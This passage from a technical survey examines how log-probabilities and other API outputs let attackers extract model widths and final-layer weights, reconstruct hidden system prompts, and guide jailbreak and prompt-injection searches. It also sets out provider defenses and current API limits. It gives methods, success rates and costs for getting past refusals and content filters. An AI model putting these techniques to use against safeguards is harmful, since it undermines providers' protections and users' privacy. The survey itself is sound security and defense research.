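All these methods recover the logits only up to a shared constant, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that rounding errors from adding the bias can reveal that constant too, if the serving software does its arithmetic in a particular way and always picks the top token.

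### Extracting the final layer

Complete logit vectors contain information about the model as well as about the next token. Just before the output, a model represents everything it has read as a list of $d$ numbers, called the hidden state. The length of that list is the model's width. The final layer is a matrix $W$ with $V$ rows and $d$ columns that turns the hidden state $h$ into $V$ logits:

$$z = W h$$

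A model's width is usually much smaller than its vocabulary. The smallest LLaMA has a width of 4,096, so only 4,096 of the 32,000 entries in each of its logit vectors are independent. A matrix made of many such vectors is therefore low-rank.

In a model with a four-token vocabulary and a width of 1, the final layer would be a single column, such as (5, 3, 1, 0), and each prompt would multiply that column by some number. One prompt might give (5, 3, 1, 0) and the next (10, 6, 2, 0), which points in the same direction. With a width of 2, two prompts could give vectors in different directions, but any third vector would be a weighted sum of those two. Someone who collects logit vectors from many prompts can therefore find the width by counting how many are linearly independent.

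With real models, rounding makes every vector look slightly independent of the others, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that measures how much each direction contributes. They looked for the point where the contributions suddenly become tiny. For five of six open-weight models, the result was within one of the true width, including 8,192 for the largest LLaMA. For GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

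The same decomposition recovers the final layer, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. A developer could apply an invertible linear transformation to the hidden state and adjust $W$ to undo it without changing the logits, so no one can tell from the outputs which version the provider uses.

The researchers then attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked them not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models.

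| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

They extracted the whole layer only from ada and babbage, for under $20 in total. After they aligned the coordinates, the typical error in a recovered weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. For comparison, random weights were off by about 0.02 in their tests on open models.

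The attack stops at the final layer because it relies on $W$ being linear, and the earlier layers are not. The researchers say the layer has no immediate practical use, but suggest that knowing it might improve other attacks. Their main point is that API access was enough to extract exact parameters from a commercial model, which they and most others had thought impractical. They discovered the method in 2020 but realized only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies that December and proposed defenses, including removing logit bias and adding noise. Google and OpenAI both changed their APIs before the paper appeared.

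### The same discovery as an auditing tool

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) reports an independent discovery of the same weakness. The researchers collected nearly 6,000 next-token distributions from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and counted between 4,600 and 4,650 independent directions. They estimate the model's true width at 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted output would add a false direction. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, though a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token could have many more. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed the figure.

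Once someone has used their method to collect enough distributions to cover every direction, the probabilities of about 4,100 tokens determine the probabilities of all the others. In their example, this reduces the API calls needed for a complete distribution from 25,000 to about 800. One person could collect the initial distributions, which takes many calls, and publish the result for everyone else.

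The set of directions also identifies the model. In tests on Pythia models, an output from one training checkpoint fitted that checkpoint but not the ones immediately before and after it. An auditor could use this to distinguish kinds of update. If a model's outputs change but its directions stay the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the directions change, the provider has probably retrained the final layer too. The same test could catch a company selling someone else's open-weight model as its own, unless the company had fine-tuned it slightly to avoid detection.

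Finlayson and colleagues conclude that these uses outweigh the harm and that providers do not need to change their APIs, while Carlini and colleagues concentrate on defenses. The two papers agree on what leaks but disagree about how much a provider's secrecy is worth. Neither paper shows that knowing a model's width or final layer lets someone do further damage. This favors Finlayson and colleagues' conclusion, but a later attack could change that.

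Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, inferred the number format a model uses for its logits from 20 log-probabilities in a single API response. Each format can represent only certain values, so they looked for a constant they could add to all 20 log-probabilities to get values the format allows. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a less precise 16-bit format. The method doesn't use logit bias, so OpenAI's March 2024 change does not prevent it.

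Log-probabilities can also reveal how a company has configured a text-generation service built on someone else's model. In *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023) inferred how such a service picks tokens, including settings such as temperature, by comparing its text with the underlying model's probabilities for the top two tokens. The attack cost between $0.80 and $40, depending on which of four versions of GPT-3 the service used. The researchers tested only services they had set up themselves, not a real product.

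### Reconstructing hidden prompts

Many products place a hidden system prompt before the user's message to tell the model how to behave. Language model inversion reconstructs such a prompt from the model's outputs. This is possible because a next-token distribution depends on all the text in the model's context, including text that has little to do with the next word.

Morris and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages. This changed the next-token distribution even when the word was far from the end of the passage, mostly in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. They then trained a second model, called an inverter, on more than two million prompts to reconstruct a prompt from the complete next-token distribution it produced. The inverter exactly recovered 27% of test prompts from Llama-2 7B and 23% from the chat version. The prompts were at most 64 tokens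 long.

That method used the distribution for a single token of the reply. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used many tokens, because information about part of a prompt may not appear until later in the reply. In their threat model, the attacker can query the model with the hidden prompt in place or with prompts the attacker chooses. At each step of the reply, the attacker can obtain the log-probabilities of a fixed set of tokens, about as many as the model's width. An API that offers a logit bias, temperature zero and the top token's log-probability is enough to obtain these, if the attacker can search for the bias at which each token becomes the top token.

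Because the final layer has low rank, about 4,600 values would capture everything in a GPT-3.5 distribution of 100,277, by the researchers' estimate. An attacker could therefore cover 21 steps of the reply for the cost of one complete distribution.

The table gives the share of prompts recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat. For each test set, the middle column shows the most successful earlier method.

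| Test prompts | Earlier method | Nazir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions similar to the training data | 23.4% | 51.1% |
| Requests for code | 16.9% | 60.5% |
| Conversations from a safety dataset | 6.6% | 13.0% |

The newer Llama 3 Instruct was harder to invert. With the same amount of training, the inverter recovered 32.6% of the instructions and 21.6% of the code requests from it, compared with 45.4% and 56.7% from Llama 2 Chat. The researchers suggest this may be because the newer model had more thorough safety and instruction training.

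Attackers can also recover prompts from text alone. An inverter that used only the model's replies was the best earlier method on the code requests, and on the instructions it came within about two percentage points of the best earlier method based on log-probabilities. *PTP* (2026) also works from replies, using a model trained to generate text backwards from the reply to the prompt. Sometimes an attacker can simply ask the model for its prompt. On the base version of Llama 2, the best handwritten request recovered 61.5% of the code requests, compared with 48.1% for Nazir and colleagues' inverter. The same approach recovered none from the chat version. Withholding log-probabilities would make the strongest known attack on chat models harder, but a password in a system prompt would still not be safe.

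Training the inverter is the biggest obstacle with a closed model. Nazir and colleagues trained on two million prompts, with up to 32 steps of output for each. At 4,600 values per step, even 16 steps would require about 147 billion log-probabilities. An attacker can compute those values directly on an open-weight model, but buying them through an API would be impractical. The researchers also propose a way to adapt a trained inverter to a new model without retraining it, which could remove much of that cost.

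A list of log-probabilities that is too short to reconstruct a whole hidden prompt can still leak private information about it, and an attacker may want only one fact. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers given only the top 20 logits could predict, with better-than-chance accuracy, attributes of an input that the question wasn't about. As few as 100 examples were enough to train the classifiers.

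### Training loss as a substitute

Some providers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on their own examples. The service reports a training loss so customers can see whether the training is working. This loss is closely related to the log-probabilities of the desired replies, which the provider may withhold elsewhere.

*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could use the reported loss to guide a search for prompt injections against Google's Gemini models. Although the loss was noisy, the attacks succeeded in 65% to 82% of cases, depending on the model, on PurpleLlama, a public set of prompt-injection tests. Attacks developed on one Gemini model also often worked on others. The researchers did not test jailbreaks, though a search for those would also aim to make a chosen output more likely.

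The researchers told Google in November 2024. In April 2025, Google restricted the training settings that customers could choose, so that they could no longer use the reported loss to learn how the original model responded to individual inputs. Such restrictions also make it harder for ordinary developers to train their models well, because they use the same settings and measurements. Screening for attackers is difficult too, since the researchers found their own training jobs indistinguishable from legitimate ones. A provider that wants to withhold log-probabilities therefore has to check every service that runs the model, including those that report them under another name, such as training loss.

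### Why the harms need separate treatment

Parameter theft mainly hurts the provider, and an exposed prompt hurts the developer or user who wrote it. Neither attack makes the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, although a leaked system prompt might help someone plan a jailbreak. A jailbreak search may need only one token's log-probability for each of up to 10,000 prompts, and the API may already return that value. Extracting babbage's final layer, by contrast, took up to 40 million queries and required log-probabilities for tokens throughout the vocabulary.

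A setting can therefore work well against one attack and poorly against another. OpenAI's March 2024 change blocked the most efficient way to extract the final layer. It also stopped jailbreakers from using the identity to read tokens below the cutoff, but they can still see a compliant token in the top 20. The risk of theft is thus a good reason for the change, and a stronger one than the risk of jailbreaks. Withholding all log-probabilities but keeping the old logit bias would have roughly the opposite effect. Jailbreakers could no longer read log-probabilities directly, but someone extracting the layer could continue with about 15 times as many queries. A limit of one million queries per account would make that extraction much slower but still allow 100 jailbreak searches of 10,000 queries each.

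The difference is clearest when a company hosts an open-weight model. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) points out that Qwen and DeepSeek publish model weights and also run public services. Withholding log-probabilities from such a service doesn't protect the parameters, which are already public, or stop a jailbreaker from computing the log-probabilities they need. Any system prompt the service adds is still secret, but an attacker can use the downloaded weights to cheaply train an inverter to recover it. Protecting that prompt may be a better reason to withhold log-probabilities here than preventing jailbreaks.

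## API settings that reduce exposure, and what providers offer now

A provider can limit what its API reveals by turning log-probabilities off, shortening the list of tokens returned with them, restricting the settings that users can combine with log-probabilities, or returning less precise numbers. Researchers proposed several of these measures to prevent theft of model parameters, and some of them do little against a jailbreak search.

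| Setting | What it stops | What it leaves open | What legitimate users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No log-probabilities | Direct readings of any token | Counting sampled replies, and recovery through a logit bias | Confidence scores and cheap audits |
| Smaller k | Readings of tokens below the cutoff | Readings of the likeliest tokens | Detail about rare alternatives |
| Chosen token only | Readings of a compliant token while the model refuses | Tiny changes in the refusal's own probability | Comparison of rival answers |
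| No values for prompt tokens | Scoring a whole user-supplied reply in one call | Scoring it token by token, if the API allows prefilling | Quick scoring of fixed texts |
| Logit bias or log-probabilities, but not both | The fastest recovery of hidden values | Ordinary top-k search, and slower recovery from the choice of token | Requests that need both settings |
| Bias that leaves the reported values unchanged | The fastest recovery of hidden values | Ordinary top-k search, and slower recovery from the choice of token | The probabilities that apply after the bias |
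| Rounding or noise | Precise recovery of parameters | Large improvements during a jailbreak search | Precision |
| Limits per prompt | Collecting a full distribution for one prompt | Searches that change the prompt every time | Repeated measurement |
| No prefilling | Forcing a compliant opening | Searching for a better prompt | Control over how a reply starts |

### How many tokens to return

A smaller k hides more of the unlikely tokens. In the earlier example of a refusal at 99.9%, cutting k from 20 to 5 raises the highest probability a hidden token can have from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000. In the worst case for the attacker, the starting prompt must then make the compliant token four times as likely as it would need to be with the longer list before the search can begin, a difference of only 1.4 in log-probability.

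*JULI* (Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025) measured the effect of k on a different kind of attack, which uses the returned log-probabilities to draw out an answer the model would normally refuse to write, instead of searching for a better prompt. The researchers attacked Llama-3-8B with different amounts of access and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 0 to 5 for how much usable harmful information they contained. On a sample of 120 replies, these ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.82. The table gives the average rating for two sets of harmful requests.

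| What the attacker can read | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Top 5 | 2.21 | 1.67 |
| Top 10 | 2.09 | 1.23 |
| Top 50 | 2.67 | 2.79 |
| Full vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens | 3.05 | 2.83 |
| Model weights | 3.44 | 3.13 |

Cutting the list from the full vocabulary to five tokens reduced the attack's effect by about a third on AdvBench and nearly half on MaliciousInstruct. The attack did slightly better with five tokens than with ten on both sets, but this is probably noise, since changing only the random seed in a separate test on the same model produced AdvBench scores from 2.30 to 2.82. The drop between 50 and 10 tokens is larger, but the experiment did not include 20, OpenAI's maximum.

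A short list is enough for this attack because most of the tokens in a harmful answer are near the top of the model's ranking. For several models, Wang and colleagues found that more than 85% of the tokens in sample harmful replies were among the model's five highest-ranked tokens at each position. LINT, an older attack designed for the top 500 tokens, was more sensitive to the length of the list. Its score on Llama-3-8B fell from 2.25 to 0.93 when Wang and colleagues limited it to the top five.

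JULI also worked on commercial models that returned log-probabilities for only five tokens. It scored 3.19 on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.74 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.06 and 0.02 for the same requests without an attack. A version of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, a form of training meant to interrupt harmful output, was much more resistant through a simulated API. JULI scored 0.75 there, compared with 0.41 without an attack and 2.35 when it had the model's weights. Returning fewer tokens may therefore help more on a model with stronger safety training, although this evidence comes from one model and one defense.

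Reducing k to zero stops JULI and forces anyone searching for a prompt to estimate probabilities by counting replies. OpenAI's Chat Completions API can generate up to 128 replies per request on models that support the option. The 3,000 samples needed for a good chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 opening would therefore take 24 requests, although OpenAI charges for the tokens in every reply.

Withholding log-probabilities can also help someone who has stolen a model evade one method of detection. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark that lets a developer check whether someone else's API is running a copy of the developer's model. The check needs top-k log-probabilities, and the researchers say it is infeasible if the service returns only text.

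### The chosen token only

An API could return only the log-probability of the chosen token at each position. During a refusal, the user would see the log-probabilities of the refusal's tokens but not those of the alternatives. If a compliant token's probability rises from one in a million to one in 100,000 and the probability of "Sorry" falls by the same amount, the compliant token's log-probability rises by 2.3, but that of "Sorry" falls by only 0.000009. An attacker would struggle to tell such a small change from ordinary variation between requests.

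With this setting, developers still get the probability of the answer the model gave, which is the most common measure of confidence. They can no longer compare it with the probability of the runner-up, which they may need to do when deciding whether a person should check a close call.

A provider could also withhold log-probabilities only when the model refuses. OpenAI's API reference lists log-probabilities for refusals separately from those for ordinary content, so a provider with a similar format could omit just the refusal list. Most developers would lose little, because they rarely need to know how confident the model was when it refused. The measure would fail whenever the system did not recognize a refusal and returned it as ordinary content.

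### Prompt tokens and prefilling

OpenAI once let users combine log-probabilities with echo, a setting that repeats the prompt in the response. This gave users a log-probability for every token of the prompt. A user could submit a request followed by a compliant reply as one prompt and read the exact log-probability of that reply, even if its tokens were too unlikely to appear in the list of most likely tokens. Attackers searching for a jailbreak try to maximize this value.

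Carlini and colleagues report that OpenAI blocked the combination in 2023 but left each setting available separately. In their own attack, they partly replaced the combination with logit bias. They used a large bias to make the model repeat the same token, so one request returned log-probabilities for several positions. OpenAI's later change to logit bias blocked this method too.

Prefilling lets an attacker score, token by token, a reply that the model did not begin, and it can also produce a jailbreak without any scoring. In 2024 experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues, prefilling reached a 100% success rate on Anthropic's Claude models without a search. This result applies to a newer Claude model only if Anthropic's API still allows prefilling for it and the model continues from the prefilled text instead of correcting itself.

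Wang and colleagues tested a short affirmative opening as a baseline for JULI, and its effect varied widely between models.

| Model | Information score without an attack | With a forced opening |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.06 | 1.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.02 | 1.29 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.04 | 1.74 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The forced opening made almost no difference on Llama-3-8B, and it scored 0.00 on a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with the deeper safety training that Qi and colleagues developed. Training can therefore remove much of the danger of prefilling without disabling the feature. The deeper training did not protect the model against someone with its weights, since JULI scored 3.98 on it with that access.

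The version of JULI tested on APIs also needs the API to continue a partial reply. A provider could block that version by refusing prefilled text, even if it kept returning five log-probabilities. Developers would lose an easy way to set the format of a reply, but structured outputs, which make the reply follow a format the developer defines, can partly replace it.

### Restrictions on logit bias

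Logit bias matters mainly because it let users recover log-probabilities that the API did not return. Carlini and colleagues say that removing the setting is perhaps the simplest defense, but note that developers use it to constrain a model's output and to imitate the effects of fine-tuning.

They also suggest replacing it with a block-list of tokens that the model must not write. This would prevent their extraction attack while preserving some legitimate uses, but it could still help a jailbreaker. In the earlier four-token example, blocking "Sorry" would raise the probability of "Sure" from 11.7% to 84.4%. A real model can begin a refusal in many other ways, so the effect would usually be smaller. A provider could also exclude common refusal words from the block-list.

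Another option is to let users set a logit bias or read log-probabilities, but not both in the same request. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extraction is about 10 times cheaper when an attacker can use both together. The number of queries differs by a factor of about 15. They compare the measure to OpenAI's earlier restriction on echo. Separating logit bias from log-probabilities would barely affect a jailbreak search whose target token is already in the top 20, because that search doesn't need a bias.

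OpenAI's March 2024 change was milder, because developers can still set a logit bias and request log-probabilities in the same call. The bias still affects the output, but the reported log-probabilities no longer reflect it.

Carlini and colleagues also propose two changes to the model itself. A developer could split the final layer in two and put a nonlinear step between the parts, which would break the linear structure that the attack depends on. This is inefficient because the new layer would be very large. The developer could instead add false dimensions to the final layer of a finished model and fill them with random noise. They used this method to make GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. Both changes protect information about the parameters but leave the next-token probabilities almost as useful to a jailbreaker as before.

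### Less precise or more expensive readings

Carlini and colleagues say that adding enough noise to the logits would prevent extraction but could make the model less useful. The same trade-off applies to jailbreaks. If an API added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each log-probability, an attacker could still detect an improvement of 2.3 by averaging about three readings of each prompt. Detecting an improvement of 0.1 would take about 1,600 readings of each prompt, which would make a search by small steps impractical.

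That much noise would make the log-probabilities too unreliable for ordinary use. The news classifier in OpenAI's guide gave its answer a log-probability of −0.028, or 97.2%. A reading one standard deviation lower would be −1.028, or 36%. If the provider kept the noise the same for identical requests, neither attackers nor developers could average it away by repeating a request.

Rounding is a better compromise if the provider rounds probabilities instead of log-probabilities. Rounded to two decimal places, the classifier's 97.2% becomes 0.97, which is precise enough for most decisions. Any probability below 0.5% becomes 0.00, so an attacker can't see a token rise from one in a million to one in 100,000. Rounding log-probabilities to one decimal place would hide almost nothing, because the attacker would still see the same rise, from −13.8 to −11.5. Rounding doesn't stop every search, however,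 and JevBreak, the attack on a decision model, takes rounding into account.

A limit on queries per prompt works against extraction because the attacker has to collect thousands of values for the same prompt. Carlini and colleagues suggest limiting logit-bias queries per prompt to one fifth of the largest width the provider wants to hide, which would be 1,638 queries for widths up to 8,192. They also note that the limit can't depend on the model's true width without revealing it, that the provider has to keep records of every user's queries, and that pooling those records to catch one person with many accounts creates a privacy risk. A jailbreak search would probably never reach the limit, because it changes the prompt after every reading.

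Some providers also require a minimum output length. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt every hour and read the log-probabilities of a single output token to detect unannounced changes to models (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). In September 2025, they noticed that requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through the gateway OpenRouter had begun to fail if they allowed fewer than 16 output tokens. OpenAI's own API had no such minimum.

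The 16-token minimum raises costs by a much larger proportion for this kind of auditor than for an attacker. At the prices the researchers give, hourly monitoring of one model costs $0.14 a year with one output token and about $1.70 with 16. A jailbreak search of 10,000 queries with 500-token prompts would cost $15.12 with one output token and $16.92 with 16, because nearly all of the cost comes from the prompts.

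### OpenAI's current rules

OpenAI now decides whether to return log-probabilities largely by whether the model reasons before it answers. In its current developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove all log-probability settings from a request unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so their users cannot get log-probabilities. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so the rule leaves log-probabilities available on those two models when reasoning is off, although OpenAI warns in its API reference that support for settings varies between models.

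This means OpenAI provides log-probabilities only when reasoning is off, which is when they are easiest to use because no hidden reasoning adds noise. A prompt that an attacker finds with reasoning off may still fail with reasoning on, because the model can then assess the request before it answers.

The restriction dates back to OpenAI's first reasoning models. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had used log-probabilities to judge the reliability of answers reported losing them after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. Another user replied that no reasoning model had offered them since o1-preview, released in September 2024. The same user said that a non-reasoning version of GPT-5 didn't return them either.

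GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, returned some log-probabilities with reasoning off, but later models behaved inconsistently. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user reported getting up to five alternatives per position from GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned one, and produced a server error when the user requested more. A later post reports 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4 mini.

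The error was generic, whereas the API normally returns a message that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. This suggests a fault more than a deliberate limit. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted confidence scores for a classifier found that both models returned an empty list of log-probabilities when the request used structured outputs. GPT-4.1 returned the values under the same conditions. These are individual users' tests, and OpenAI may have changed the behavior since.

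OpenAI also plans to shut down the models on which researchers demonstrated log-probability search: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on October 23, 2026, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027. The published success rates will then describe models no longer available through OpenAI's API. An attacker could still try the same search on a newer model with reasoning turned off, but its success rate there is unknown.

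OpenAI still returns scores from its content filters. A developer using Chat Completions can have a moderation model check the prompt and the reply, and can either block flagged content or receive a score for each category of harm. Hayase and colleagues used such scores to find text that the filter would not flag. An attacker needs to get past both the language model and the filter, so a provider that withholds log-probabilities but returns filter scores has protected only the language model.

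The scores matter less if the provider also runs filters that users cannot query separately. OpenAI describes real-time classifiers on GPT-5.6 that screen for misuse related to cyberattacks and biology. They can block a reply or pause it for several seconds during review. An attacker who has defeated the optional moderation model would still have to get past these classifiers.

### Other providers

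The broadest count comes from Chauvin and colleagues, who sent a one-letter prompt to all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter in 2025. An endpoint is one provider's version of one model. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities on request. Each endpoint counts equally, however many people use it. Results through OpenRouter may also differ from what providers return directly, as the minimum output length for GPT-4.1 did.

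Every xAI model available at the time returned log-probabilities for eight tokens per position. Microsoft's Azure and the hosting company Fireworks returned five, and the other providers returned 20. The researchers tracked GPT-4o on both OpenAI and Azure, so a user could see four times as many alternatives for the same model by choosing OpenAI. A developer that wants to limit exposure has to apply the limit to every company that resells its model.

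The table combines this count with findings from other papers. The entries for 2025 describe older models, and providers may have changed their limits since.

| Provider | Models and year | Maximum log-probabilities per position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, 2026 | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 2026 | None with reasoning on; up to 20 with reasoning off, if the model supports it |
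| Azure | Models including GPT-4o, 2025 | 5 |
| Anthropic | Claude models, 2025 | None |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, 2025 | 5 |
| xAI | All models on OpenRouter, 2025 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1, 2025 | 20 |
| Fireworks | Open-weight models, 2025 | 5 |
| Other hosts that returned them | Open-weight models, 2025 | 20 |

The hosts' open-weight models included Alibaba's Qwen and several from Mistral. These results don't cover Alibaba's and Mistral's own APIs, which may have different limits.

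Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months, and 151 of them belonged to six companies that mainly host open-weight models. Much of the log-probability access in their data was therefore for models that an attacker could download anyway.

### Stated reasons and guesses

Carlini and colleagues, who include an OpenAI employee and several Google DeepMind researchers, state that OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in early 2024 in response to the extraction attack. They describe the 2023 restriction on echo as a similar defense but don't say what OpenAI wanted to prevent.

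OpenAI does not explain in its GPT-6 guide why it withholds log-probabilities when a model reasons, and the API's error message states only that reasoning models don't support them. In the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one user suggests that OpenAI was already calculating a separate set of probabilities for users, to hide information about special tokens, and eventually dropped the feature. Nobody from OpenAI confirms this in the thread. The company may also have decided that the numbers would mislead developers, since the probability of an answer after one chain of thought does not show how often the model would reach that answer.

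Providers may also withhold log-probabilities to hinder distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's outputs. The log-probabilities of 20 candidate tokens contain more information for training than the chosen token alone. Withholding them would make distillation less efficient, but a rival could still train on the text. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether stealing part of a model is any more dangerous to its developer than the distillation that ordinary access already allows.

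Preventing jailbreaks doesn't fully explain OpenAI's rule either. If that were the main aim, OpenAI would have good reason to withhold log-probabilities for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna when reasoning is off, because each value is most informative in that mode.

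## Attacks that need only the model's text

An attacker without log-probabilities has to judge each attempt by the text of the reply. The simplest signal is whether the model refused, but this doesn't show whether a failed attempt came close. The wording of the refusal can reveal more. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies into seven kinds, including a flat refusal, a refusal with a safe alternative, an answer to a harmless reading of the request, and a reply that both declines and complies. A change from a flat refusal to a reply that does both suggests that the attacker is making progress.

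| Feedback | What the attacker learns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refused or not | Whether this attempt worked | Any progress short of success |
| Change in the refusal | Whether the reply has moved towards an answer | Changes too small to alter the text |
| Share of repeated samples that comply | A rough probability of compliance | Rare replies, unless the sample is very large |
| Another model's verdict on the reply | How close the reply came to a full answer | What the target nearly wrote |
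| The target's own comparison of two inputs | Which input is more likely to work | The size of the difference |

### Asking the target to compare two inputs

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues replaced the log-probability with the target model's own comparison of two inputs. Their program works like the random search described earlier, but to decide whether a change helped, it prompts the target to pick the version more likely to have the desired effect. It checks the results by sending the chosen input on its own.

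Asking the model to rate each input separately would be less useful than asking it to compare two. Models tend to reuse a few values when they rate their own confidence, so two similar inputs usually get the same score. If a change raised the probability of compliance from one in a million to one in 100,000, a model using a scale from 0 to 100 would probably answer 0 both times. A comparison shows the model two inputs that differ only in that change and forces it to choose one, which is all that random search needs.

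The answer is still a prediction, so it can be wrong. The researchers suggest asking several times and taking the majority answer. If each answer were independently right 70% of the time, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time but would take three times as many queries.

The table shows the text-only jailbreak results alongside those of the log-probability search reported earlier. The text-only search could use up to 200 queries per request.

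| Target model | Before the search | With log-probabilities | Text only | Mean queries, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | Not available | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | Not available | 40% | 79.3 |

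On the four models that returned log-probabilities, the text-only search did at least as well as the search that used them. The two Claude models did not return log-probabilities, but the text-only search still worked on every request to the older model and on 20 of the 50 requests to the newer one.

The mean of 79.3 queries for Claude Sonnet 4 apparently counts only the successful searches. If the 30 failed searches each used the full budget of 200 queries, they alone would bring the mean over all 50 requests to 120, and the attacker would have made about 380 queries for each success.

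All of these runs began with prompt templates that Andriushchenko and colleagues had tailored to particular models, so the comparisons were only partly responsible for the success. Zhang and colleagues therefore also started from random suffixes on two models. On Llama-3.1-70B, the search still succeeded on every request and needed 16.6 queries on average instead of 15.2. The template clearly helped on Claude Sonnet 3.5, where the success rate fell from 100% to 78% without it and the mean rose from 12.5 queries to 27.9.

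Some of the remaining success may come from trying many different inputs, regardless of how the model answers. The jailbreak results include no control that accepted changes at random, which would separate this effect from that of using the model's answers. The evidence from random starts also doesn't cover Claude Sonnet 4 or any OpenAI model, so it can't show how much the template contributed to the results on those models.

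The researchers made the same comparison for prompt injection.

| Target model | Before the search | With log-probabilities | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6% | Not available | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | Not available | 62.5% |

On each of the two OpenAI models, the methods differ by one case out of 56. For these attacks, withholding log-probabilities would have barely changed the success rate.

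Log-probabilities helped much more in a third experiment, where the researchers altered photographs to stop a model from recognizing the objects in them. With 1,000 queries per image, the search succeeded on 21.0% of images against Qwen2.5-VL-7B when it used only the model's text and 96.5% when it used log-probabilities. For the 72-billion-parameter version, the figures were 47.4% and 82.5%. One possible reason is that an image attack combines many slight changes, which a model has trouble telling apart, whereas a few changed words may be enough for a jailbreak.

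The researchers conclude that more capable models are easier to attack in this way. The Qwen results only partly support this. The larger model was more vulnerable to the text-only search but less vulnerable to the search that used log-probabilities, which suggests that it was better at making comparisons rather than easier to fool in general. Among the jailbreak targets, the newer Claude Sonnet 4 was much harder to attack than Claude Sonnet 3.5.

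The attack also requires the model to make the comparison. GPT-4o mini consistently refused to do so for jailbreaks, which left the search without a signal. It did make comparisons for prompt injections, perhaps because a hidden instruction to send an email looks harmless next to a request for a weapon. Zhang and colleagues suggest training models to refuse feedback that could guide an attack, restricting statements of confidence about security-sensitive inputs, and looking for long series of similar queries. The first two could hinder people with good reasons to ask a model how sure it is, and would not stop attackers from getting feedback from a different model.

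### Guidance from a second model

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, an automated attack in which one language model, the attacker, writes prompts and another judges whether the target's replies are jailbreaks. If a reply isn't a jailbreak, the attacker model reads the prompt, the reply and the verdict, then writes a new prompt. The judge gives only a yes or a no, but the attacker model can also learn from what the target wrote.

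PAIR's prompts are ordinary prose, so a perplexity filter is less likely to catch them. Each rewrite can change the whole approach, while a random search replaces a few tokens at a time, which helps explain why PAIR needs so few queries. The researchers ran 30 conversations of up to three rounds for each of 100 requests, or at most 90 queries per request.

The reported average number of queries covers only successful requests. The last column also includes failures, assuming each used all 90 queries.

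| Target model | Success rate | Queries per success, as reported | Queries per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
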